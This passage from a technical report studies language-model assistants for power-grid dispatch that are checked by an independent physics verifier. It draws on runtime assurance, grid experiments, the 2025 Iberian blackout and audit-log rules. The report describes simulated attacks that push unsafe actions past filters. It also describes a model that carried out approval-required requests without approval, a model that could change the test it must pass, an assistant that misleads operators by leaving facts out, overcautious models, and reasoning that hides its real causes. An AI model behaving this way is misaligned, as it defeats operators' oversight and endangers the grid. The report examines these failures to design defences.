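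The verifier does not check whether the second proposal is economical. Outputs of 150 and 50 MW would also be safe, and cheaper. A model that always proposed safe but wasteful dispatches would pass every time, so the control room would still need an optimiser to find the cheapest safe dispatch.

### Runtime assurance and safety shields

Runtime assurance means monitoring a controller while it operates and overriding it when it is about to do something unsafe. Engineers used it in other fields long before anyone applied it to language models. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simpler, verified backup. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* describes how this approach has been extended to self-driving cars.

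*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives a Simplex rule very close to the release rule. The system passes on the main controller's command if the predicted next state is safe, and otherwise uses the backup's command. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that some engineers use this method to certify advanced controllers that cannot meet current standards on their own. These engineers put most of the burden of proof on the monitor, the switching logic and the backup.

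Safety shields apply a similar idea to programs that learn by trial and error. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) presents a method for building a shield from a formal safety specification. The shield does not depend on how the learning program works, but it needs at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which situations. This requirement is a serious obstacle in many fields, but less so for grid operators, who already maintain such a model for contingency analysis.

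When Simplex refuses an action, it hands control to a backup that can keep the system safe. A dispatch verifier instead makes no change and leaves the decision to the operator, which is safe only if the grid is already safe. Suppose the three-bus grid is running at 180 and 20 MW, and the model proposes 160 and 40 MW. If line 1–3 then failed, line 1–2 would carry 160 MW, still above its limit, so the release rule refuses the change. The grid stays at 180 and 20 MW, where the same failure would cause a larger overload.

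A control room would therefore need a second rule for a grid that is already outside the safe set. The verifier could release an action that reduces at least one violation and worsens none, while still reporting the grid as insecure until no violations remain. Without this rule, a strict verifier could block helpful actions when the operator most needs them.

### What researchers have tested

*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025), an early system of this kind, accepts partial progress in roughly this way. It divides the work among five software modules. The first reads the network and finds violations, the second uses a language model to plan a remedy, and the third applies the plan to a simulated copy of the network. The fourth, a validator, then solves the copy again. If the plan has not improved the network's condition, the validator undoes it and requests another. The fifth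 module writes a summary.

Six models from OpenAI and Google were tested on three standard grids, the largest with 69 buses, in scenarios with up to 29 simultaneous violations. Four models resolved every scenario, while the two smallest resolved 63 and 44 per cent. All six used the same validator, which can reject a bad plan but cannot make a weak model find a good one, so the difference came from the models' planning.

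The success rates are weaker evidence about dispatch than they seem. The models could choose where to place new batteries, which no control room can do in a few minutes. The validator checked the repaired grid for voltage problems, overloads and disconnected buses, but the reported checks did not include the N-1 rule. Zhang and colleagues call the system an exploration and want human oversight before any live use.

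Rafy tested the release rule more directly, on a standard 14-bus grid with DC power flow. A random program stood in for the language model. In each of 500 trials that imitated an attack, the program had an 84 per cent chance of proposing an unsafe action, and it proposed 421 in total. A format check stopped none of them, because every command was well formed. A filter that searched the accompanying text for suspicious phrases let 210 through, while the verifier released none.

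That zero is much weaker evidence than it looks, because Rafy used the same DC model, with the same line ratings, to define which actions were unsafe and to determine which ones the verifier released. Any other result would have meant a programming error, and Rafy acknowledges that the experiment tests whether the code follows its own rule. Rafy also set the line ratings artificially to create difficult cases. The comparison with the other defences is more useful, since it shows that neither checking an action's format nor searching for suspicious text can replace calculating its physical effects.

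The case for leaving the physics to a solver is stronger. Rojas and colleagues gave three 2026 models the data for standard grids and asked for the voltages and line flows, first without a solver and then with one. They varied the demand and generator settings at random so that the models could not simply recall published answers. The average errors in line flow were:

| Model | 14 buses, no solver | 118 buses, no solver | 118 buses, with solver |
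|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.23 MW | 67.83 MW | 0.0016 MW |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.29 MW | 53.66 MW | 0.0025 MW |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.13 MW | 98.79 MW | 0.0025 MW |

Without a solver, GPT-5.5 also gave answers for the largest grid in which the power entering and leaving each bus differed by an average of 83 MW, when the two must be equal. The errors in the last column are tiny because the solver did the calculation and the models only had to run it and report the result. Newer models may do better without a solver, but a control room gains nothing by using them to replace one that is already fast and accurate.

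Access to a solver helps less when the model has to decide what to do. In a second experiment, Rojas and colleagues gave GPT-4o 39 faulty grids to repair. It fully repaired 17 when it had tools and repeated attempts, compared with 3 when it had to propose a single action without running any calculation. The solver does not explain the whole difference, because the first setup also allowed many more attempts. Even with tools and repeated attempts, the success rate fell from 62 per cent on the 14-bus grid to 23 per cent on the 57-bus grid, which is still far smaller than the grid a real system operator runs.

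Rojas and colleagues also propose checking each number in the assistant's reports against the solver's value. The Greek system goes further and does not let the model write the numbers. The model refers to each result by a label, and separate software inserts the value, unit and time. Mylonas and colleagues ran this system with four language models, and it enforced its rules on permitted tools, step limits, approvals and sources for numbers in all 1,416 runs. When they removed the protective software, one model carried out all 45 requests that needed approval without getting approval.

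Those 45 requests were for simulations and forecasts, so the experiment did not test commands to grid equipment. The rules did not guarantee a relevant answer either. In 11 of 310 ordinary runs, the main model chose the wrong data source or settings, such as solar output in place of wind, and then reported genuine numbers that did not answer the request. Checking the numbers in a summary also cannot reveal an overload that the summary leaves out.

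*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find dangerous failures, and focuses mainly on what they leave out. The pilot used a 39-bus grid with 1,035 possible pairs of line or transformer outages. Each agent could run an exact DC calculation for only 80 pairs and had to report the 20 worst. A hidden program then recalculated every pair and compared the results with the agent's report. One measure is the false-safe rate, the share of dangerous cases that the agent did not both report and support with a calculation.

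On average, GPT-5.5 found 30 per cent of the 20 worst pairs of failures. A simple rule that tested the most heavily loaded lines first found 52 per cent, and random choice found about 8 per cent. None of the language models tried to fix the problems they found, although they had a redispatch tool. This search is harder than N-1, and the limit of 80 pairs was artificial because a computer could easily calculate all 1,035. Still, the result is a good reason not to let the model choose which failures the verifier tests. The system operator should maintain the list of failures, and the verifier should test all of them every time.

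### What the design offers a regulator

A verifier enforces operating limits before an action takes effect, whereas a NERC audit usually finds a violation afterwards. The verifier's safe set can use the same limits that NERC's standards and Europe's System Operation Guideline require system operators to respect. If two sources give different limits for the same line, the verifier can apply the lower one, as NERC requires. In the testing that the AI Act requires, a European provider could sensibly measure the share of unsafe proposals that get past the verifier.

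The design also produces reasons that an auditor can check. Anyone with the grid model can recalculate a reason such as "Line 1–2 would carry 180 MW after the loss of line 1–3", which isn't possible with a language model's account of its own reasoning. Rafy's prototype stores each decision in a log that reveals later tampering.

Most importantly for certification, an auditor can test the verifier without testing the model, using New Zealand's method for dispatch software. The three-bus grid could be one test case, in which the verifier must refuse 180 and 20 MW, give the right reason, and release 140 and 60 MW. Auditors could repeat thousands of such cases after every change to the verifier, and the results would stay valid when the utility changed its language model.

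The check only works if the verifier is independent of the model in practice. If the model's account can edit the contingency list or raise a line rating, the model can change the test it has to pass. The verifier should have its own account, configuration and update process, and a supplier that updates the model should not be able to change the verifier at the same time. The verifier would also need the strictest cybersecurity protection, because an attacker who took over a verifier that holds the control credentials could do harm within NERC's 15-minute limit.

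## What a verifier cannot establish

A verifier's guarantee is only as reliable as its predictions, which depend on ratings, measurements and network records that may be wrong, and on equations that leave out part of the physics. The verifier also checks one command at a time, so it cannot establish whether that command was a good choice or whether the grid needed a different one.

### Wrong ratings and loads

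In the three-bus example, the verifier released a dispatch of 140 MW from generator 1 and 60 MW from generator 2. This put 113.3 MW on line 1–3, which had a rating of 130 MW in the verifier's grid model. If hot, still weather has cut every line's true rating by 20 per cent and nobody has updated the model, line 1–3 can carry only 104 MW, and the released dispatch overloads it by 9 per cent before anything has failed.

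The contingency results are wrong too. If line 1–3 fails, line 2–3 has to carry all 200 MW to the city, but its true emergency limit is 176 MW. No combination of generator outputs prevents this overload. The control-room operator would have to find supply inside the city or prepare to disconnect some of its demand, but a verifier with the old ratings would report that the grid is secure.

Rafy measured how often such errors let unsafe actions through. The verifier kept its original model of the 14-bus grid, while a second program judged 1,000 proposals using altered loads or ratings. In one series, the true demand at each location differed from the measured value by a random amount in either direction, up to a set percentage. In the other, every true rating was lower than the modelled one by that percentage. The verifier accepted these shares of the truly unsafe actions:

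| Size of error | Load errors | True ratings below modelled ones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Rating errors did more damage because they all went in the same direction, whereas load errors partly cancelled out. The exact percentages would differ on a real grid. Rafy set each line's rating at 1.35 times its normal flow, or at 25 MW if that was higher, so a 20 per cent cut left the more heavily loaded lines with ratings only 8 per cent above their normal flow. Many real lines have more spare capacity.

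These errors matter more if the model can try again after a refusal. If each unsafe proposal had a 5.63 per cent chance of acceptance and the attempts were independent, at least one of ten would be accepted 44 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but a model that adjusts its proposal until it passes will often finish right at the verifier's limit, where a small error in that limit does the most harm. A cap on attempts would reduce the risk, though it would sometimes stop the model before it found a good remedy.

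The usual protection against incorrect ratings is a safety margin. If the verifier treats every rating as 5 per cent lower, it still releases the dispatch of 140 and 60 MW in the three-bus grid. It refuses 150 and 50 MW, which is cheaper and, if the original ratings are correct, safe. With a 10 per cent margin, it refuses every dispatch, because losing either of the city's lines puts 200 MW on the other and the reduced limit is 198 MW. With ratings that follow the weather, the verifier would refuse fewer safe actions, but the utility would have to install and maintain the equipment that supplies those ratings.

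Inaccurate grid models have also contributed to blackouts. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), a technical note written by the US research institute EPRI and paid for by the Spanish utilities Iberdrola and Endesa, describes one in Brazil in 2023. The system operator's real-time tools did not accurately model equipment that connects to the grid through power electronics, as most wind and solar plants do, so staff did not know how much risk they were taking. One 500-kilovolt (kV) line tripped, nearby lines followed, and about 30 million people lost power. A verifier using the same models would have missed the same risk.

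### When the model and the verifier share a mistake

A verifier that runs on its own computer and comes from a different supplier may still use the same state estimate and network records as the language model. If those records contain a mistake, the model may propose an unsafe action and the verifier may approve it because it looks safe to both, so their agreement is no more reliable than the records.

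In a common-cause failure, one fault defeats several parts that were supposed to protect against each other's mistakes. Having different people write the parts protects against this less than it seems to. In a 1986 experiment, which Xia cites, John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 versions of a program that students had written independently from one specification. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict. A language model and a power-flow program differ far more than those versions did, but that does not help when both receive the same wrong data.

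Xia tested the problem on a standard 123-node model of a local distribution network, with 26 solar installations added. Each of 1,654 requests would let a few of these installations export more power, which raises local voltage. A request was unsafe if it would push the true voltage above 1.05 times nominal. The verifier applied AC power flow and standard tests for bad measurements to the utility's records, while a hidden simulation represented the real network.

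With correct records, the verifier approved 3 per cent of unsafe requests. Errors in the records raised that share considerably, and checking against separate meters brought it down again:

| Error in the records | Unsafe requests approved by the ordinary verifier | With separate meters and a partial trial |
|---|---|---|
| Solar installation listed on the wrong one of the three phases | 42% | 12% |
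| Line impedance 60% higher than recorded | 24% | 10% |
| Voltage regulator's setting reported one step too low | 14% | 1% |
| Inverter's voltage control listed as on when it was off | 12% | 3% |
| Wrong switch positions | 0% | 0% |

The tests for bad measurements detected the wrong switch positions, but the verifier then also rejected every safe request until someone corrected the records.

For the separate check, the verifier read smart meters at the four points with the largest predicted voltage rises. It added the predicted rise to each reading and compared the total with the limit. If the request passed, the verifier allowed a quarter or half of the change and checked that the voltages rose as predicted. Falsified measurements did more damage than mistakes in the records. With these measurements, the ordinary verifier approved 95 per cent of unsafe requests, while the separate check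 approved 3 per cent, or 20 per cent when the falsification was tailored to it.

The separate check refused 22 per cent of safe requests, compared with 3 per cent for the ordinary verifier, and its meter readings take minutes to obtain. A voltage margin of 0.5 per cent protected about as well against errors in the records, but refused 51 per cent of safe requests. Xia chose requests very close to the limit, so both methods would refuse fewer in ordinary operation. The meters were also not completely independent of the utility's records, which listed the phase each meter was on, so a wrong label could affect both the calculation and the reading used to check it.

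Xia also let three Claude models read the meters but did not require them to. When the records listed the wrong phase, the models caused violations in 4, 1 and 0 of 23 unsafe requests, compared with 13 for a script that relied on the state estimate. A capable model with its own source of evidence can therefore catch mistakes that an ordinary verifier misses. But the models were overcautious, releasing only 68 to 76 per cent of the power requested in safe cases.

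Transmission grids have more measurements than distribution networks, so these rates do not apply to them directly. But wrong data also affected transmission control rooms in 2003 and 2011. A transmission verifier could check the reported flow on an important line against a neighbouring system operator's reading, or against data from phasor measurement units, which take time-stamped readings many times a second.

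### What a steady-state check would have missed in Spain

A calculation based on accurate data can still miss a danger if it leaves out the cause. The grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), this was the most severe blackout in Europe for more than 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

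In the half hour before the collapse, power and voltage on the grid swung back and forth in two separate episodes. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes a 0.63-hertz oscillation that came from power electronics in southern Spain and a 0.2-hertz oscillation in which large parts of the European grid swung against each other. Spanish and French staff reduced exports and reconnected transmission lines, and the oscillations stopped.

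These measures also raised the voltage. A high-voltage line produces reactive power, which raises voltage, but consumes more of it as its load increases, so a lightly loaded line can be a net source. Reconnecting lines added sources of reactive power, and reducing exports reduced the load on the lines already in service. Voltages stayed within the permitted range.

Many wind and solar plants in Spain absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage was. For a power factor of 0.98, Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, give the relationship as

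$$
Q = P\,\tan(\arccos 0.98) \approx 0.203\,P
$$

where $P$ is active power and $Q$ is the reactive power absorbed. Large plants reduced their output by about 500 MW in the 48 seconds after 12:32, so the grid lost about 100 megavars of absorption just as voltages were rising.

At 12:32:57, protection against high voltage disconnected a transformer near Granada, along with plants that were producing 355 MW and absorbing 165 megavars. Losing that absorption raised the voltage elsewhere. Another 727 MW disconnected at 12:33:16 and 928 MW a second later, and each loss made the next more likely. By 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

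A verifier using DC power flow would have missed all of this because DC power flow assumes every voltage is nominal. AC power flow would have calculated the voltages, but they would not have looked alarming. Just before the Granada trip, the 400 kV grid there was at 417.9 kV, below both the 420 kV limit usual in continental Europe and Spain's 435 kV limit. Albustami and Taha explain that a plant's protection may respond to the voltage on the other side of its transformer, which control rooms often do not measure.

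Ordinary contingency analysis would have removed the Granada plants and calculated the new voltages on the transmission grid. It does not include the overvoltage settings inside other plants, so it would have treated those plants as still connected. Spanish rules required plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so even plants with correct settings could begin to disconnect while the grid still satisfied Spain's operating limit. Power Magazine reports that some plants disconnected below the required level.

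Steady-state calculations also leave out how long a remedy takes. Spain had reactors (coils that absorb reactive power), but staff switched them by hand and had disconnected some when voltages dipped during the oscillations. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of their capacity was in service, and staff could not connect the rest in time. In a power-flow program, a reactor that staff need several minutes to switch has the same effect as a device that responds in a tenth of a second.

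A verifier could also have started from a wrong assumption about the remaining power plants. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish system operator, said that it assumed in its daily calculations that all generators met their legal obligations. ENTSO-E found that the reactive power of some conventional plants matched the required values less often than the rules demanded.

Voltages in Spain exceeded 1.1 times nominal for 16 seconds, but Europe's incident criteria count a voltage violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds, according to a chapter of ENTSO-E's final report reproduced in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026). A verifier that copied this threshold into its safe set would have found no voltage violation before the collapse.

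A stricter steady-state check might still have helped earlier in the day. EPRI found that voltages in several parts of Spain had risen above the normal range during the morning, so a verifier with a firm 420 kV limit could have blocked the reconnection of a line that would raise them further. But the operators were reconnecting lines to stop oscillations, which do not appear in a steady-state calculation, so the check would have covered the rise in voltage but not the effect on the oscillations.

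### The cost of adding the missing physics

Dynamic simulation calculates how voltages, generators and their controls behave from moment to moment. It can show whether generators stay synchronised after a fault, whether oscillations die away and, if the model includes protective relays, which plants disconnect. It needs a separate run for each event, relay setting and operating point, whereas contingency analysis needs one power-flow calculation per event.

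Albustami and Taha propose a faster check for overvoltage cascades. For each plant, it calculates how much of the remaining voltage margin an event would use:

$$
K_i=\frac{\Delta V_i}{V_i^{\text{trip}}-V_i}
$$

Here $V_i$ is the voltage at plant $i$'s relay, $V_i^{\text{trip}}$ is the voltage at which the relay acts, and $\Delta V_i$ is the voltage rise that the event causes. A relay with no time delay acts when $K_i$ reaches 1. Suppose a relay acts at 1.10 times nominal voltage and the voltage there is 1.08 times nominal. Losing one neighbouring plant raises the voltage by 0.015 times nominal, which uses 75 per cent of the margin. Losing a second raises it by the same amount, bringing the total to 150 per cent, so this plant also disconnects and may cause others to do so.

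In tests on five simulated grids, the method flagged every event that caused a further disconnection within the period it covered, and it never declared a plant safe if the plant went on to disconnect in that period. One grid, with 2,000 nodes, was meant to reproduce how the Iberian blackout spread, but it was not a model of Spain's grid. It didn't collapse in any of 57 simulations near its original condition, so Albustami and Taha had to stress it with more renewable plants and fewer conventional generators. The results are encouraging for a screening tool, but they don't show how the method would perform with a real utility's data.

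If the utility does not know a plant's relay settings or where the relay measures voltage, a verifier cannot certify that the plant will stay connected. A strict verifier would reject any action that depended on that plant, and in an area with many small solar systems it might reject nearly every action. Power Magazine notes that Spanish operators could neither monitor nor control most rooftop systems, some of which also disconnected as voltages rose.

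The utility also has to add the right physics to the verifier. Automatic schemes that disconnect demand when frequency falls worked as designed in Spain and Portugal but could not stop the collapse. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the expert panel's finding that much greater inertia, which slows changes in frequency, would not have kept the grid synchronised. A verifier that simulated frequency accurately but did not model overvoltage protection could therefore have approved the same actions. AC power flow may be enough to check routine changes in output. Dynamic studies take time that is better spent checking line or reactor switching on a stressed grid.

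### Safe steps that lead to a bad position

If every prediction is exact and each check uses current data, a series of released commands can never take the grid outside the safe set, but it can still use up a resource that the safe set doesn't include. Suppose the city in the three-bus grid has a battery that stores 60 megawatt-hours. On a mild afternoon, a model proposes discharging it at 20 MW to save fuel. The verifier repeats its check every five minutes and releases the command 36 times, which empties the battery in three hours.

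In the evening, the city's demand rises to 230 MW. If line 1–3 failed, line 2–3 would have to carry all of it, but its emergency limit is 220 MW. The battery could have supplied the other 10 MW from inside the city. The two generators cannot, because their power arrives over the same lines. Each of the 36 commands was safe when the verifier released it.

A look-ahead check would test each proposal against the forecast for the coming hours and track the battery's charge. Covering six hours in five-minute steps takes 72 times as many calculations as checking a single step, though computers can do simple ones quickly. Forecast errors are a larger drawback, because the verifier would have needlessly blocked use of the battery on evenings when demand stayed below 220 MW.

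Commands can also follow one another too quickly. EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage in Spain that morning and warned that rapid switching can outpace tools that run every 5 or 10 minutes. Waiting for a new five-minute run before each of a hundred actions would take more than eight hours. A verifier that waited only for a new state estimate, which typically takes no more than 30 seconds, would add about 50 minutes. That delay is reasonable in normal operation but could be harmful in an emergency.

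### Failure to act and poor choices

A verifier can only check what the model proposes. The model might miss a developing problem, or keep proposing remedies that fail the check until it is too late. The solver-checked agent that Rojas and colleagues tested cut total violations by about half but did not fully repair most of the faulty grids.

Rafy's prototype partly addresses this problem by treating "do nothing" as a command and testing it against the current state. A utility could run that test every few minutes, whether or not the model had proposed anything, and alert the control-room operator whenever inaction would leave a limit violated. Existing contingency analysis already does much of this checking. The test would produce more alarms, and operators may start ignoring them if too many concern minor problems.

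A model can also propose a safe but wasteful dispatch. In the three-bus grid, 100 MW from each generator satisfies every limit but costs $7,000 an hour at the prices in the two-line example. The split of 150 and 50 MW is equally safe and costs $5,500. It would be worse to disconnect some customers when moving generation between plants would have been enough. Rafy's limit on disconnected demand does not test whether a cut is necessary.

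The verifier could compare each proposal with an optimiser's answer and refuse any that would cost much more or disconnect demand unnecessarily. This would add another calculation and sometimes block a choice that was expensive for a good reason, such as keeping a plant running before a storm that was missing from the optimiser's inputs. The verifier could instead show the operator both the proposal and the optimiser's answer, but reviewing them would take up the operator's time.

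### Advice that never becomes a command

A verifier tests only commands, so it cannot catch a model that influences the grid through what it tells operators. At 12:22 on 28 April 2025, for example, an assistant could truthfully have told Spanish operators that the oscillations had stopped without mentioning that the remedy had also raised the voltage. That omission could have drawn their attention away from the voltage, which was the greater danger. If an operator had then left the reactors disconnected, there would have been no command for the verifier to test.

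Checking the message's numbers would not reveal the omission. As with summaries of contingency results, the operator could first read a list from conventional software, but this list would have to include shrinking margins as well as breaches. If reading it took one minute in every five-minute dispatch cycle, it would take up a fifth of the shift. The utility could shorten the list by raising the threshold for including a problem, but too high a threshold would leave out the early signs that matter most.

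### Limits that conventional software shares

Many of these weaknesses existed long before language models. Real-time dispatch software uses the same state estimate and line ratings, and much of it relies on DC power flow. The cheapest dispatch also often loads a line as heavily as the rules allow, so a rating that is 20 per cent too high can cause as serious an error in an ordinary optimiser as in a verifier.

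This makes it hard to justify demanding a perfect grid model for LLM-assisted dispatch alone. A change in two plants' output poses the same physical risk whether an optimiser or a language model proposes it, so a regulator that accepts the optimiser's change after a steady-state check has little reason to require more for the language model's. Extra checks are easier to justify when the language model can do things that the optimiser cannot. PJM's real-time optimiser adjusts plants that are already running, and PJM's staff have long experience of its errors. A language model might combine line switching, battery use and redispatch in a way that no engineer has studied, in a part of the grid model that nobody has had reason to test.

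## Records an investigator would need

If a control-room operator approves a language model's proposal and a line then overloads, an investigator would have to find out whether the model, the verifier, the data or the operator's judgement was at fault. NERC's standards already require system operators to keep some of the evidence, and the EU AI Act will require automatic logs, but neither requires a complete record of how a model influenced a decision.

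### Retention periods in North America

NERC sets a different minimum period for each kind of evidence:

| Evidence | Standard | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance recordings | PRC-002 | Retrievable for 10 days |
| Real-time assessments | TOP-001-6 | Rolling 30 days |
| Operator logs and voice recordings | TOP-001-6 | 90 days |
| Voice recordings of operating instructions | COM-002-4 | 90 days |
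| Security event logs | CIP-007 | 90 days |
| Starting a plan to correct a breach of an operating limit | TOP-001-6 | Rolling 12 months |
| Other evidence about operating instructions | TOP-001-6 and COM-002-4 | Current and previous calendar year |
| Prolonged breaches of limits that prevent cascading failures | TOP-001-6 | Three calendar years |
| Evidence of compliance with cybersecurity rules | CIP standards | Three calendar years |
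| Reports of serious events | EOP-004-4 | Since the last audit |

The retention periods for operations records come mostly from NERC's *TOP-001-6* and *COM-002-4*. Doble's *Building an Effective NERC Evidence Retention Program* quotes the three-year clause for cybersecurity evidence. NERC has posted the worksheets that auditors will use with the CIP standards revised for virtualization, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026).

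Audits are normally three years apart, so 30 days of assessments cover less than 3 per cent of the time between them. Auditors can ask for other evidence about the rest of that period, and investigators can order a utility to keep records for longer, but nobody gives that order until they know something is wrong. If a hosted assistant began leaving out small overloads in June and staff noticed in September, the utility could already have deleted June's assessments without breaking the standard.

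COM-002-4 accepts voice recordings, transcripts of recordings or operator logs as evidence that staff used repeat-back in an emergency. If the assistant produces the transcript, the utility should keep the audio too, because a speech-recognition error could change whether a reply appears correct.

According to a FERC supporting statement, EOP-004-4 requires an organisation to report a serious event within 24 hours of recognising it or by the end of the next business day, whichever is later. The reporting thresholds are based on consequences, such as a large loss of customer demand or a control centre's complete loss of monitoring for 30 minutes. A dangerous LLM proposal that the operator rejected would not meet them, so the utility would have to collect such near misses on its own initiative.

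### What the AI Act requires

The Florence School of Regulation notes that the duties for high-risk AI systems include record keeping. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system. Other EU or national law can change these periods.

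The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. For a dispatch assistant, it does not specify whether the log must include the prompt, the documents the model read, the state of the grid or the operator's response. It also sets no standard for clock accuracy and requires no method of detecting tampering. The Act does not clearly rule out a log that contains only times and the words "recommendation issued", which would be nearly useless to an investigator.

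With a hosted model, the supplier may control the log of the model's actions while the utility controls the log of the operator's actions, and each has to keep only its own log. The utility should give every request an identifier that appears in both logs, or an investigator may have to match entries by time alone.

The Act also protects evidence after an accident. Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning of it. Until it has told the authorities, the provider may not alter the system while investigating in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. A supplier that hosts a model for a control room should therefore be able to preserve the exact version in use, even if it was about to replace that version.

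### Gaps in the Iberian evidence

The inquiry into the blackout of 28 April 2025 shows how long companies may need to keep evidence. ENTSO-E appointed an expert panel on 12 May 2025, and the panel published its final report on 20 March 2026, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout* (ENTSO-E, 2026). Under a 90-day retention rule, companies could have started deleting voice recordings of the event on 27 July, when the panel had held four of its 16 meetings. Under a six-month rule, they could have deleted logs almost five months before the final report. Companies involved in a blackout of that size know they should preserve evidence, so short minimum periods are more dangerous after small incidents whose importance becomes clear later.

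The panel had more than 300 gigabytes of data, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*. Red Eléctrica (2025) said its own "black box" of system records contained millions of data points. The worst gaps were in other companies' data. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that Portugal and France supplied their data on time, but several Spanish distribution companies and generators did not.

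Confidentiality was one reason for the delays in collecting data. In its letter *Data Collection for the investigation of the 28 April 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2025), ENTSO-E asked the Spanish government for help because some companies said the law prevented them from sharing data. It promised to keep the data confidential and use them only for the investigation. The delays slowed the panel's original timetable, and some information was still missing in October, according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025).

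Other evidence was never recorded. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's finding that it could not establish why some generating units had disconnected before the blackout, because their owners had no fault recordings. Digital Substation adds that there were too few phasor measurement units to reconstruct the earlier oscillations fully. To help close a similar gap in North America, FERC approved PRC-028-1, a standard for disturbance monitoring at wind, solar and battery plants, in February 2025 (NERC, *FERC Orders/Rules 2025*, 2025).

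Even good recordings were hard to put in order. At one substation in Badajoz, solar plants disconnected at 12:33:16.460, when the recorded voltage was 435.4 kV. A phasor measurement unit calculates each value from a short stretch of the voltage wave and gives it a single timestamp, so the recorded voltage could already include the rise that the disconnection caused. That made it weak evidence that high voltage had caused the disconnection. Plants at a second substation disconnected 0.36 seconds later. In October 2025 the panel still did not know why either group of plants had disconnected.

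The panel also had to estimate some losses. It put the next group of disconnections at about 930 MW, but the change in frequency suggested more than 1,100 MW. The final report warned that its sequence of events might be incomplete because some clocks were not accurate enough and the system operator could not see parts of the grid.

An LLM assistant would add more clocks to reconcile, since the energy management system (EMS), the model's supplier, the verifier and the operator's screen may each record their own times. If the supplier's clock is two seconds slow, a proposal can appear to come before the alarm that prompted it. PRC-002 requires disturbance recorders to stay within 2 milliseconds of standard time. An assistant's log could be less precise, because people take seconds to respond, but all its parts should use the same time source and record any known clock error.

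### The record of one decision

In the earlier hot-weather example, heat cuts the rating of each line into the city to 170 MW, and an assistant proposes moving 30 MW of generation to the city plant. A useful record of that decision might contain the following:

| Field | Example | What an investigator could check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Measurements from 14:04:52 to 14:04:56, proposal at 14:05:10 | Whether the data were fresh |
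| Grid snapshot | Measurements, state estimate, breaker positions, ratings and contingency list | Whether the inputs matched the real grid |
| Model and prompt version | Model file's hash or supplier's version name, standing instructions, settings and full prompt | Whether anything had changed since the last test |
| Documents retrieved | Hot-weather procedure, with its edition and the passage used | Whether the model used the edition in force |
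| Tool calls and results | Contingency analysis found 200 MW on one line after the other failed | Whether the model reported the result correctly |
| Proposed action | City plant from 100 to 130 MW and distant plant from 200 to 170 MW, by 14:20 | Whether the later instruction matched it |
| Verifier version and result | Released, with 170 MW on the remaining line and a limit of 170 MW | Whether the calculation was correct |
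| What the operator saw | Saved copy of the display, including warnings | Whether important facts were visible |
| Time taken | 41 seconds from display to approval, with two other proposals waiting | Whether there was time to check |
| What the operator did | Approved without changes and telephoned both plants | Whether the plants received the right numbers |
| What the grid did | Both plants reached their targets by 14:18, with 85 MW on each line | Whether the prediction was accurate |

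The snapshot has to contain the data themselves, because a reference to "the 14:05 state estimate" is no help if the EMS has since overwritten that estimate. Separate software should save the snapshot before the model starts, so that a fault in the model cannot affect which data are saved.

An ordinary software log would probably omit what the operator saw on the display. Suppose the assistant warned that the new dispatch left no spare capacity after a line failure, but the warning was on a second page that the operator never opened. An investigator who had only the model's output might conclude that the operator had ignored the warning. The record should include the order of items on the display and the pages the operator opened.

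The time an operator takes to approve a proposal is more informative across many decisions than in a single case. One four-second approval doesn't prove carelessness, because the operator may have studied the same overload for ten minutes before the proposal arrived. But if an operator takes about four seconds whether a proposal changes one plant or switches five lines, approval has probably become a habit.

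The utility also needs records of proposals that the operator rejected or changed, or that the verifier blocked. For each alarm summary, it should save every alarm and contingency result that the model received, so that an investigator can find omissions.

### The model's explanation as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering, and almost any model will explain an answer if asked. The model generates this text as it does the answer, one token at a time, and an investigator cannot assume that it describes the calculations that produced the answer.

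In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Newer models may do better, but an investigator would need evidence for the particular model in use.

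A model's later explanation of how it reached an answer can also be wrong. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced part of the calculation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

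An operator might ask, "Is this the faulty meter again?" The model could adopt the suggestion, then explain its answer by citing voltage readings without mentioning how the question was worded. An investigator could test for this by running the saved case many times with the original question and many times with a neutral one. If the model blamed the meter in 90 of 100 runs with the original question and 15 of 100 with the neutral one, the wording had a large effect, even if the written reasoning didn't mention it.

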